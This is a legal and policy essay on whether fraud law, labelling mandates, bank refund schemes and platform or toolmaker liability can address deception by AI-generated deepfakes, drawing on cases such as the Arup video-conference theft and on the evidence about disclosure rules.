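A victim of deceit can recover the financial loss caused by relying on the false statement. English courts award all loss that flowed directly from the fraud, even if nobody could have foreseen it. American courts usually award what the victim paid minus the value of what they received. In a business deal, they may instead award the value the fraudster promised minus the value the victim received. Many states also allow punitive damages.

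### When silence counts as a lie

Most people who publish a fake say nothing about whether it is AI-generated, so their liability depends largely on when the law treats silence as a misrepresentation.

Silence by itself is usually lawful. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a 1942 Massachusetts case, the buyer of a house lost a suit alleging that the seller had known about termites and not disclosed them. The court saw no way to make a special rule for termites, and a general duty to disclose would have exposed almost every seller to a lawsuit over every defect.

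The law treats half-truths differently from silence. Section 529 of the second Restatement, which *Half-Truths* discusses, treats a literally true statement as fraudulent if the speaker knows that what it omits makes it materially misleading. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied this idea in *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), where the sellers had advertised a house converted into apartments, along with its rental income, without mentioning that the conversion violated zoning rules. Under this rule, anyone who chooses to speak about a subject must disclose the material facts that bear on it. In 2026 a Massachusetts appeals court drew the same distinction between silence and half-truths in a case against Philip Morris.

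Active concealment is also fraud. An old treatise on contracts explains in *Other Instances Where Silence May Be Fraudulent* that hiding something is very different from failing to mention it. In an English case from the 1980s, builders who covered up dry rot in a flat were liable for deceit because the fresh surface implied there was no rot. Cropping the label off an AI video, or stripping its provenance metadata before a sale, looks like the same kind of conduct.

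Finally, some people have a duty to speak. Trustees owe one to beneficiaries, lawyers to clients, and insurance applicants to insurers. The Restatement extends the duty to facts basic to a transaction if one party knows that the other is mistaken about them and that the other would reasonably expect to be told. *Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, a guide to Texas law, treats silence in breach of a duty to speak as equally actionable as a lie. In California, according to Thompson Coburn's *No Crystal Ball Required* (2024), the victim must prove that a defendant with such a duty concealed a material fact in order to defraud, that the victim did not know the fact and would otherwise have acted differently, and that damage resulted.

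Passing off AI content as real is often a misrepresentation in itself, even without any duty to disclose. *Silence As To Quality Of Goods Sold May Be Fraudulent*, in the same treatise, suggests that someone who offers goods that appear to be of a certain kind represents that they are what they seem. Likewise, someone who presents a realistic AI-generated video as a recording falsely represents, by conduct, that a camera recorded those events.

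Whether passing off AI-generated content as something else is fraud depends on whether its origin mattered to the deal. A collector who pays for wildlife photographs and receives generated pictures has been cheated, but a diner who mistakes the AI-generated olive grove in a menu's background for a photograph has not. Liability in effect requires people to be honest about AI only where it matters to the deal, and its supporters would say the law should require no more than that.

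### Whether a labelling duty could change the answer

If a victim can win a concealment case by pointing to a duty to disclose, a labelling statute might create that duty. The two rules would then reinforce each other, because a hotel that left off a required label would face a fine and perhaps a fraud claim from a guest.

Securities law suggests that breaking a disclosure rule may not amount to fraud. Langevoort (2025) explains that American courts hold companies liable for silence only where they already owed a duty to speak, although a company that does speak must tell the truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors could not sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, even of information that a regulation required, unless the omission made something the company had said misleading. A court could easily decide that a missing AI label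 likewise carries only the penalty the legislature set for it and is not fraud.

A more promising route is indirect. If a labelling law works well enough that people expect realistic pictures without a label to be photographs, an unlabelled AI picture will imply that it is a photograph, which it would not have done before. A victim can then sue over the misleading picture instead of the missing label. FIRE objects to labelling laws on the grounds that people will trust unlabelled content more, but that trust would also make it easier for victims to prove that the content misled them.

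Other legal systems may be more receptive. Section 3 of Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to dishonestly withhold information that one has a legal duty to disclose, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. That duty can come from a statute. In Germany, people harmed by a breach of a law intended to protect individuals can claim damages, but it is unsettled whether Article 50 of the AI Act is such a law. The Act itself gives deceived people no right to damages.

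Congress could settle the matter in the United States by giving deceived buyers a statutory right to sue, but the AI Labeling Act that Schatz introduced in the Senate does not include one. Even a generous court would require buyers to prove intent, reliance and loss. A duty to label also adds nothing against a thief who has already lied about his identity.

### Prosecutors and regulators

Public authorities also enforce their own versions of fraud law, so enforcement does not depend entirely on victims suing. These versions do not require several of the elements that make a private claim hard to prove.

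American prosecutors rely mainly on the wire fraud statute, which covers anyone who uses interstate or international electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences. The usual maximum sentence is 20 years. The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that the lie must be material, but prosecutors don't have to prove that a victim relied on it or lost anything. Someone who uses a cloned voice in an interstate call to try to steal money has therefore committed the crime even if the person who answers isn't fooled.

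Britain's Fraud Act is similarly broad. Section 2 applies to a person who dishonestly makes a false representation in order to gain money or property, cause someone else a loss, or expose them to the risk of one. A misleading statement counts as false, and the speaker need only know that the statement might be untrue or misleading. The offence does not require anyone to believe the statement, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

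Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act goes further because the commission does not have to prove intent. It prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, which the commission defines as representations or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. Only the commission can enforce it, but most states have similar statutes, and many let consumers sue.

The best precedent for AI content is *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965). A television commercial appeared to show a shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered in sand. The Supreme Court held that the undisclosed prop was deceptive whether or not the cream could soften real sandpaper, because viewers thought they were seeing proof. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising*, a law firm's commentary, treats the case as a guide to AI images of products, on which no court has yet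 ruled directly. An advertiser who presents an AI-generated demonstration as a real one is in much the same position as Colgate. Section 5 of the FTC Act can therefore require disclosure of AI, but only where authenticity is part of the sales pitch. Loeb & Loeb also warn that a small "AI-generated" notice may not be enough when a synthetic customer describes an experience that nobody had.

In April 2024 the commission added a rule that prohibits impersonating a government agency or a business, including a company's officers and employees. The rule closely fits the case of the cloned executive. It does not cover impersonating an actor or a grandson, because they are private individuals, although the commission proposed extending it to them in February 2024. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the commission's usual way of obtaining refunds for victims in court. The rule gives the commission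 another way to obtain them, and exposes knowing violators to penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

| Law | Who enforces it | State of mind | Must a victim have relied? | Must there be a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit or fraud | The victim | Knowledge or recklessness | Yes | Yes |
| US wire fraud statute | Prosecutors | Intent to defraud | No | No |
| UK Fraud Act, section 2 | Prosecutors | Dishonesty, and intent to cause gain or loss | No | No |
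| FTC Act, section 5 | Federal Trade Commission | None | No | No |
| FTC impersonation rule | Federal Trade Commission | None; knowledge for penalties | No | No |

Some members of Congress want to add AI to this list by name. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for mail, wire and bank fraud committed with AI, without criminalizing anything that is now lawful. A supporter of FIRE's position might ask why a thief should serve longer for cloning a voice than for imitating it well. One possible answer is that AI lets the same thief try the fraud on many more people.

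### The person who was impersonated

The actor in the celebrity endorsement has no fraud claim but may have claims for defamation and appropriation. Defamation covers a false statement that damages someone's reputation, as the apparent endorsement of an investment swindle probably would. Appropriation, which overlaps with what American states call the right of publicity, covers the commercial use of a person's name or likeness without permission.

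FIRE considers these claims adequate. Ball also prefers to rely on existing law, but found five kinds of gap when reviewing it state by state.

- Some states recognize no right of privacy or no right of publicity, and a few recognize neither.
- Some protect only certain people, such as public figures. The actor could sue there, but the chief financial officer could not.
- Many allow a claim only if the use was commercial, which excludes a fake that someone made to humiliate a colleague.
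- Some do not protect a person's voice.
- Some go too far the other way and allow a claim without any malice, or over content that merely resembles somebody.

The first four leave injured people without a remedy, and the last could make honest users afraid to publish. Many state deepfake laws passed by 2024 did little about either problem because they protected politicians but not ordinary citizens, or covered only sexual images. Ball proposes a statute that would protect everyone, in life and for up to five years after death, against digital replicas distributed with malicious or deceptive intent, with exceptions for satire, news and political speech. This is a real concession that "fraud is still fraud" solves the clerk's problem but not the actor's.

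English law also has gaps, because it recognizes no general right in one's own image. The singer Rihanna stopped the retailer Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it, but only by showing that buyers would think she had endorsed it. The actor could make the same argument, but a private person could not if their face had not been used to sell anything.

### The Arup fraud, element by element

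The theft of $25 million from the British engineering company Arup in Hong Kong resembles the case of the cloned executive and is the best-known test of fraud law against a deepfake.

The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police's account of the fraud. An employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The police believe the fraudsters had generated the conference in advance from public video and audio, so the employee never interacted with anyone. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent payment instructions through a messaging service. A police officer explained in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) that everyone else on the call was fake.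 The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts.

Hong Kong inherited the English tort of deceit. The fraudsters clearly made a false statement when they claimed that the chief financial officer was present and had ordered the payments. They made this claim through an email, a video and a series of messages, which favours liability because fraud law treats the whole sequence as one lie. A rule on labelling deepfakes would apply only to the video, and Article 50 would have required no visible label on the email or the messages even if AI had written them.

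Fabricating a meeting of executives is necessarily deliberate, so knowledge and intent are clear. The loss of about HK$200 million was Arup's because the employee was acting for the company.

The employee's initial doubts complicate the element of reliance. According to Fortune (2024), he had suspicions at first but put them aside, and he discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. In an American state that requires reasonable reliance, a defendant would argue that somebody with doubts should have made that call before sending 15 payments. The plaintiff could answer that the employee had just seen several colleagues who seemed to confirm the story. Under English law the plaintiff would hardly need that answer, because a victim can rely on a lie without fully believing it. In *Hayward v Zurich* (2016), an insurer had settled an injury claim that it suspected the claimant was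 exaggerating, and Britain's Supreme Court let it recover the money when proof emerged. Hong Kong courts are not bound by that decision but often find such decisions persuasive.

Arup therefore had a nearly perfect claim but no known defendant to sue. The police had made no arrests by February 2024 and were still investigating in June. In August 2025, according to ETC Journal (2025), the authorities had still not publicly identified the culprits. *Multi-million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses*, by the law firm Stewarts, also reports no arrests. By contrast, in their first deepfake case, the Hong Kong police arrested nine people in August 2023 for conspiracy to defraud. The nine were suspected of using face-swapping software to obtain loans in other people's names. That case involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of Arup's loss.

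A newer case shows how prosecutors use the old laws when they do find suspects. In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men, alleging that their group took about $129 million and turned it into cryptocurrency. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that employees got an email from their supposed chief executive about a confidential deal, then a call in the executive's cloned voice, sometimes with a cloned image. The caller referred them to a lawyer at a major firm, whom one of the men allegedly also impersonated, working from a handwritten script. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering, all of which were crimes long before anyone could clone a voice with AI, so supporters of liability are right that the law did not need a new offence for this. Police arrested the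 men in Spain and Britain, and Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which gives the sum in Australian dollars, reports that the extradition requests are still pending. No court has convicted the men.

### The satirical video and the hotel room

A deceit claim over the comedian's video lacks intent and loss, and it also lacks a statement of fact for most viewers, who recognize the confession as a joke. A stranger who reposts the clip without its title may know that the confession is false and want voters to believe it. That would supply the lie and the intent, but there would still be no loss to compensate. If the stranger added a link asking for donations to "stop" the candidate, donors would lose money because of the lie, and prosecutors could charge wire fraud.

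The candidate might sue the reposter for defamation. In the United States, a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. This is possible to prove against someone who deliberately removed the title, but very difficult against someone who shared the clip in good faith. A claim against the comedian should fail because a parody that no reasonable viewer takes literally does not assert anything false.

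If the hotel knew it had no such room, the guest's damages for deceit would be small. They would be roughly the difference in value between the room pictured and the room the guest got, plus any resulting expenses.

Suppose instead that an employee asked an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph, and the tool added a sea view to the window. If the employee noticed and published the picture anyway, that is fraud. If nobody looked closely, the hotel was only careless, and the claim for deceit fails under *Derry v Peek*, though the guest may have a claim for breach of contract. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against an American hotel under section 5, because the picture misled customers whatever the hotel intended. The tort of deceit was designed for lies and handles this kind of mistake poorly, and such mistakes are likely to become common as more editing software generates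 new detail by default.

If the room exists and the AI picture shows it accurately, the guest has no claim against anybody, even if they thought the picture was a photograph, because they got the room and view it showed. Article 50 might still require the hotel to label the picture.

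## The case for combining labels with liability for platforms, banks and toolmakers

Arup had a strong fraud claim but nobody to sue, and a labelling duty would have worked only if the thief had complied with it. Supporters of a third position conclude that both rules target the wrong party. The stolen money passed through bank accounts, and somebody's software produced the faces. Banks and software companies can be found and sued, and they have assets to pay damages.

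The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970, writing about accident law, that a loss should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if someone else was more to blame. That may be a bank, which may notice that a new account is suddenly receiving large sums from strangers, something the clerk sending the money cannot see. Shavell, comparing liability and regulation, also favoured using the two together where neither works well enough alone.

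Disclosure also affects who is liable. A clear label can protect an honest speaker, and a platform that hides who paid for a fraudulent advertisement can owe money to the people who believed it.

### The label as a defence

Under Article 50, omitting the label is itself the violation. Several American election laws instead prohibit the deception and let people avoid liability by adding a label.

A 2023 Washington State law lets a candidate sue the sponsor of an election advertisement that contains synthetic media. The candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the advertisement contains a realistic but false depiction that gives a fundamentally different impression of what the candidate said or did. The sponsor can win by showing that the advertisement carried a legible notice that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated". Without the notice, the court can stop the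 advertisement and award damages. Minnesota's law has no express exception for labelled deepfakes, so a label there is at most evidence that nobody would have been fooled.

Under a rule like Washington's, which makes disclosure a defence to liability, most people who use AI would not need to think about labels. A hotel with an accurate AI picture could ignore the rule, and a comedian could add a notice to a clip and be protected. A stranger who cropped out the notice and reposted the clip would not have that protection, whereas Article 50 of the EU AI Act places no duty on the stranger. The defence would not help a fraudster, because he would have to warn his victims to use it.

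This approach is slower than checking for a missing label, because somebody has to show that the content is deceptive before the label matters. In the last weeks of a campaign, that delay could make the law useless.

A legislature that extended this defence beyond elections would also have to limit it to lies about the content's origin. Otherwise, a notice on the celebrity endorsement would excuse the lie about the fund.

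The main objection is that a notice large enough to satisfy the statute can ruin a joke. A federal judge struck down California's law requiring labels on digitally altered campaign material on free speech grounds in August 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace* (2025). Supporters can answer by exempting evident satire and requiring proof of an intent to deceive. With both limits, though, the rule looks a lot like ordinary fraud law without the requirement of financial loss, and the label contributes less to preventing deception.

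### Making banks refund victims

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer. The industry calls this authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the customer authorises the payment. The *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, describes the scheme.

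1. The victim reports the fraud to the bank that sent the money.
2. That bank normally has five business days to refund the loss, up to £85,000. It may deduct up to £100.
3. It can refuse if the customer was not cautious enough, for example by ignoring relevant warnings, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the fraud harder to resist.
4. The bank that received the money pays half.

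The last step was the biggest change because banks holding fraudsters' accounts had generally paid nothing before. Nobody has to identify the thief, prove intent or establish whether a voice was synthetic.

The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and, in most cases, transfers between a customer's own accounts. Investors who believed the celebrity endorsement could recover most of their money if they paid by domestic transfer, but not if the swindler had them pay through a crypto exchange. The scheme would not reimburse a company the size of Arup, or the hotel guest, whose complaint about the room is a civil dispute.

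By the end of March 2026, banks had refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in eligible claims (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). But about 137,000 of the 438,300 claims customers made were not eligible. Frontier's broader measure, which includes many losses the scheme excludes, shows a smaller improvement.

| Frontier's measure | Before the scheme | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of APP losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
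| Fraudulent transfers per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| APP losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| APP losses on international payments (excluded) | £21 million in 2023 | £60 million in 2025 |
| APP losses on payments to crypto exchanges (excluded) | About £59 million in 2023 | About £153 million in 2025 |

The evidence suggests that liability led banks to prevent fraud as well as refund victims. Frontier estimates that APP losses over Faster Payments, the main domestic transfer system, were 21 percent lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent, while none of the five that had received the least cut its rate by more than 23 percent. Banks also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to hold suspicious payments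 more often and monitor incoming money more closely.

This is decent evidence, but it isn't experimental, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Firms with unusually bad figures also tend to improve somewhat anyway. Other things were also changing. Many large banks had already been refunding customers under a voluntary code, the regulator had started publishing firms' fraud figures, and some banks acted before the rule took effect. But online payments were growing and fraudsters were getting better AI tools, which might have pushed losses up without the scheme.

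UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, disputes the fall and found that APP fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two date frauds. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim. Frontier counts it when the payment was made, and leaves out frauds that victims took more than six months to report. Investment frauds can take a year and a half to surface, so many of the 2025 claims probably concerned payments made before the scheme began.

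That explanation is becoming less convincing. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that APP losses rose by a further 22 percent in the first half of 2026 and the number of cases by 25 percent. Advance fee frauds, in which the victim pays up front for something that never arrives, more than doubled, and victims usually notice those fairly quickly. UK Finance's figures also include business and international payments, so they cannot show that the scheme failed, but the fall in its first year may not have lasted.

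Some fraud has also moved to payments that banks don't have to reimburse. The consumer group Which? reports that the largest increase in 2025, of 269 percent, was in transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the mandatory scheme does not cover. Frontier puts the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. After adding its estimate for frauds not yet reported and attributing the whole rise in international fraud to the scheme, Frontier gets a range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Financially, then, the scheme may only have broken even, though these figures leave out the distress that people avoid when a fraud fails.

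### Careless customers and costs passed on

Banks have long warned that customers who expect a refund will stop being careful. But only 24 percent of consumers knew about the refund scheme in January 2025, and the rest cannot have become careless because of it. This argument will weaken as more people learn about the scheme. The regulator answers that banks rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care. That is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless.

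Another objection is that banks will pass the cost on, so that careful customers pay for everyone else. Frontier found that total refunds had not changed, because banks were refunding a larger share of smaller losses, but that prevention and administration cost an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. That is roughly £1 a year for each British adult, which seems a reasonable price for insurance against losing one's savings. For most firms, refund costs rose by less than 0.5 percent of revenue, if at all, but for one they rose by 2.6 percent.

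Passing costs on to customers is a bigger problem when it removes a firm's reason to prevent fraud. The consultancy Grant Thornton reports that payment firms serving businesses often charge the cost of refunds to their corporate customers. A firm that does this loses nothing when its controls fail. A firm that has to compete on price for ordinary customers still profits from stopping fraud more cheaply than its rivals.

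### Narrower rules in Europe, Singapore and Australia

EU law already makes banks refund payments that the customer did not authorise. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a press release about a Polish phishing victim, the bank must refund first even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. It can then try to recover the money from the customer, but must prove the negligence. These rules don't help customers who were tricked into approving the payment themselves.

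A new Payment Services Regulation would help some of those people. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone impersonating the bank, if the customers tell the bank and report the fraud to the police. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the text by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to the compliance software company Finologee, so refunds are unlikely to begin before the second half of 2028. The clerk would still get nothing, because the thief impersonated the chief financial officer and not the bank.

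Singapore assigns fraud losses according to fault. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, gives banks and telephone companies specific duties. Banks must, for example, send transaction alerts and delay risky actions for 12 hours after a customer sets up a new security token. Telephone companies must filter text messages for malicious links. A bank that fails in a duty bears the whole loss. If only the telephone company fails, it bears the loss instead, and if both meet their duties, the victim bears it.

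This gives companies a clear target and leaves customers a strong reason to be careful. But it covers only phishing that leads to unauthorised payments, so neither the clerk nor the investors could use it. Total scam losses in Singapore fell by about an eighth in the first half of 2025, but this is weak evidence of the framework's effect, because in most scams there the scammer persuades the victim to transfer the money.

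Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which its parliament passed in February 2025, is broader. It allows the government to require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. Companies that fail to do so can be fined more than A$50 million, and victims can seek compensation from them. The duties apply to a sector only once the government designates it, so there are no results yet to compare with Britain's. Before-and-after figures can also mislead. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, before the framework became law.

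### Platforms and the advertisements they sell

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, Business Quarter reports, 58 percent of British APP cases began on online platforms and 16 percent through telephone networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses. Platforms may also profit from the fraud. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald cites internal documents in which Meta, Facebook's owner, projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

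The EU's payments regulation would make platforms share the cost of fraud. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes an agreement under which a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would have to compensate the banks that refunded the victims. This could cover the celebrity endorsement if the swindler also posed as the investors' bank. If he posed only as a fund, the bank would owe no refund under the impersonation rule and would have nothing to claim from the platform.

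Taiwan has gone furthest in combining disclosure with liability. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act dates from 31 July 2024, according to *Taiwan*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The act requires large advertising platforms to disclose who commissioned and paid for each advertisement, and whether it contains a deepfake or AI-generated image of a person. They must also remove fraudulent advertisements promptly after the authorities notify them. A platform that breaches these duties can be fined and held jointly liable with the swindler for victims' losses.

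For the investors, this is a much better disclosure rule than Article 50. It tells them who is behind the advertisement as well as how it was made, and it applies to a company that has a reason to comply. If the platform gets the name wrong or leaves it out, the investors can sue the platform.

Enforcement began with the disclosure duties. The government fined Meta NT$1 million in May 2025, and the Taipei Times (2025) reports a second fine of NT$15 million (about $500,000) weeks later, over 23 cases in which Facebook had not identified an advertisement's sponsor. In a later batch that led to a fine of NT$2.5 million, TVBS News counts 1,686 advertisements without proper disclosure and only 77 that Meta had failed to remove in time. Checking for a missing name is evidently easier than proving that a platform was slow, which is a point in favour of disclosure. But these fines are tiny for a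 company of Meta's size.

It is hard to tell whether Taiwanese people now lose less money. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports nearly 59,000 scam advertisements for the 18 months to September 2024, and Taiwan News reports that Facebook removed more than 38,000 in the first three months of 2025. The increase could mean better enforcement, more fraud or both. Police complained at the time that Meta acted only after they reported an advertisement, and described the work as an "endless loop".

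The standard objection to platform liability is that it leads to over-removal. A platform that risks paying for what it leaves up, and risks nothing by taking it down, will remove lawful content, such as the satirical video, whenever somebody complains. Supporters can reply by limiting liability to paid advertisements, as Taiwan does. The platform takes money for these, can check the buyer's identity in advance, and does little damage to public debate if it delays one for a day. This reply is convincing for the investment fund but less so for a political advertisement, where a day may matter a great deal.

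### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a large obstacle to this design. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If the investors sue the social network for showing them the celebrity endorsement, the network will answer that the swindler provided it.

States cannot simply legislate around Section 230. California passed a law that would have barred large platforms from hosting deceptive AI content about elections. Haynes Boone reports that a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, without ruling on the free speech arguments, and that the state appealed.

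Victims of scam advertisements have found a few partial ways through.

- **A broken promise.** In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California let people who had lost money to deceptive Facebook advertisements sue for breach of contract, because they said Meta had promised in its terms to act against such content. The court rejected their other claims, including negligence. A platform could respond by promising less.
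- **A contribution to the advertisement.** The Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over fake investment advertisements that used his likeness. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, since Meta's own advertising tools might have helped to create the deceptive content.
- **Intellectual property.** Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), an appeals court in Philadelphia held that this includes a state right of publicity. The appeals court in California reads the exception as covering federal law only, so the actor in the celebrity endorsement might be able to sue the platform in one city and not in the other.

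These rulings let claims go ahead but did not order Meta to pay anyone. In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued the company, alleging that it knowingly profits from scam advertisements. Congress could settle the question by narrowing Section 230 for paid advertising. Banks cannot use Section 230 as a defence, because moving money is not publishing, so a British-style refund rule would avoid the problem. Federal law generally makes American banks refund unauthorised electronic transfers, but not transfers that consumers were tricked into making.

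### Liability for toolmakers

The last party that could be held liable is the company whose software made the fake. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, likeness and voice, including simulations of the voice. It allows lawsuits against anyone who supplies software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. The person impersonated can sue without having been deceived, which fraud law would not allow the actor to do.

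The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. People could sue anyone who knowingly made or published an unauthorised "digital replica" of them, for $5,000 to $25,000 per violation or their actual losses. Platforms would avoid liability if they removed replicas after a complaint, and suppliers would be liable for tools "primarily designed" to make them. OpenAI, Google and the main film and music industry groups support the bill. Members of both chambers introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, but according to Haynes Boone neither judiciary committee had voted on it by October 2025. Bloomberg Law reported inaction in Congress in June 2026, which suggests that the bill had still not advanced.

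FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* objects that platforms would delete content without first checking whether they had to, and that the bill's phrase "primarily designed" is vague enough to cover open-source developers whose models sometimes produce a face resembling a real person. It also points out that the bill's exceptions for documentary, historical and biographical works don't apply if the work gives the false impression that the person really took part. FIRE's example is a teacher who shows a class a realistic AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy.

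Labeling the video is a fairly easy answer to that last problem. A clear notice should remove the false impression and preserve the exception, much as a notice protects an election advertisement in Washington State. The objection about over-removal is harder to answer. The bill lets defendants recover legal fees from somebody who sues in bad faith, but that doesn't help when a platform deletes a lawful parody after a complaint, without a lawsuit.

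The Federal Trade Commission tried to hold toolmakers liable without a new law. Under its "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company that gives others the means to deceive consumers can itself violate section 5. The theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer labelled underwear as wool when much of it was cotton, and sold it to shops that knew what they were buying and resold it to customers who didn't.

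In September 2024 the commission applied this theory to Rytr, an AI writing service with a feature that turned a few words into a detailed customer review. The commission alleged that the reviews included details the user had not supplied, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from offering such a feature. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the complaint did not show that anyone had used the drafts to deceive. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025, and that December the commission set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation without good reason.

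The reversal did not abolish the theory, but it makes the commission unlikely to use it against general-purpose tools for now. Unlike Winsted's underwear, which was falsely labeled when it left the factory, a draft review deceives nobody if the user corrects it or never posts it.

General-purpose tools are hard to handle under every version of this design. If the law holds companies liable whenever someone misuses their software, they may withdraw features that translators, film studios and people with speech disabilities use legitimately. A "primary purpose" test avoids this, but it protects the ordinary voice-cloning service that a fraudster is most likely to choose.

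Singapore's approach to banks suggests a compromise. A legislature could list precautions, such as marking output and checking that a person has agreed to have their voice cloned. A company would be liable for a victim's loss only if it skipped them. Marking output would then protect the toolmaker from liability as well as warn the clerk. The thief could still run an open-source model on his own computer, and then the bank might again be the only party able to pay.

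## When mandated disclosure has worked in other fields

Most AI labelling laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But governments have long required disclosures from lenders, tobacco companies, restaurants and advertisers, and researchers have studied many of the results. Lawmakers like disclosure rules partly because they are cheap. Oxford Law Blogs (2026), discussing company law, describes them as less costly and less prescriptive than the alternatives, and often the only feasible option, but these advantages don't show that the rules work.

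### The argument that disclosure fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known attack on mandated disclosure in a 2011 article and a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a summary for The Regulatory Review, they argue that mandated disclosure does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good.

The book reviewed in *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015) starts from the fact that people don't read disclosures. According to the review, the book tells how Richard Posner, a celebrated American judge, signed the papers for a home loan without reading them. This is sensible, since reading every disclosure would leave little time for anything else. Many people would also rather not make the decision at all. In one study the book cites, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment.

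People who do read disclosures often don't understand them. The law makes specialists disclose because their customers know little, but that lack of knowledge also makes it hard for customers to use what they are told. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) lists some of the evidence Ben-Shahar and Schneider rely on. In one study, 90 percent of consumers did not understand how a loan's annual percentage rate relates to a simple interest rate. In another, only 22 percent could use a food label to work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of bread.

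Even a shorter, clearer form has to compete with other disclosures for people's attention. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed one for mortgages that did well in laboratory tests, but it is only one of at least 50 forms borrowers receive when they complete a mortgage. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call too much information within one disclosure the overload problem, and too many disclosures the accumulation problem. They compare attention to a common pasture, because every lawmaker uses a little more of it and no agency has the power to reduce the number of disclosures.

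AI labels are short, so overload is hardly a problem, but accumulation could be a serious one. If a large share of advertisements, illustrations and videos carries the same label, people may stop noticing it, much as they click through cookie requests.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abolish most disclosure mandates without waiting for a substitute. They compare these mandates to bloodletting, which doctors were right to give up even though they had no cure to replace it.

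### Partial success

Craswell agrees with about 85 percent of this but denies that the evidence shows near-universal failure. By his count, Ben-Shahar and Schneider think a disclosure must clear nine hurdles, from the legislature correctly identifying a problem to the consumer correctly analyzing the information. They treat trouble at any hurdle as failure of the whole disclosure. But if 90 percent of borrowers misunderstand a percentage rate, 10 percent understand it. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes and the cost of the disclosure. A warning that corrects the beliefs of 8 percent of patients about a fatal side effect is well worth printing.

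A disclosure that corrects a false belief can also undermine a true one. Craswell describes an experiment with an advertisement in which UPS correctly claimed to be cheaper than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 the next morning. Of the people who saw it, 37 percent wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. A disclaimer limiting the comparison to morning delivery cut that share to 29 percent, but it also cut the share who correctly believed that UPS was cheaper in the morning, from 47 to 33 percent. An AI label on the hotel's picture could likewise make guests doubt a room that really exists.

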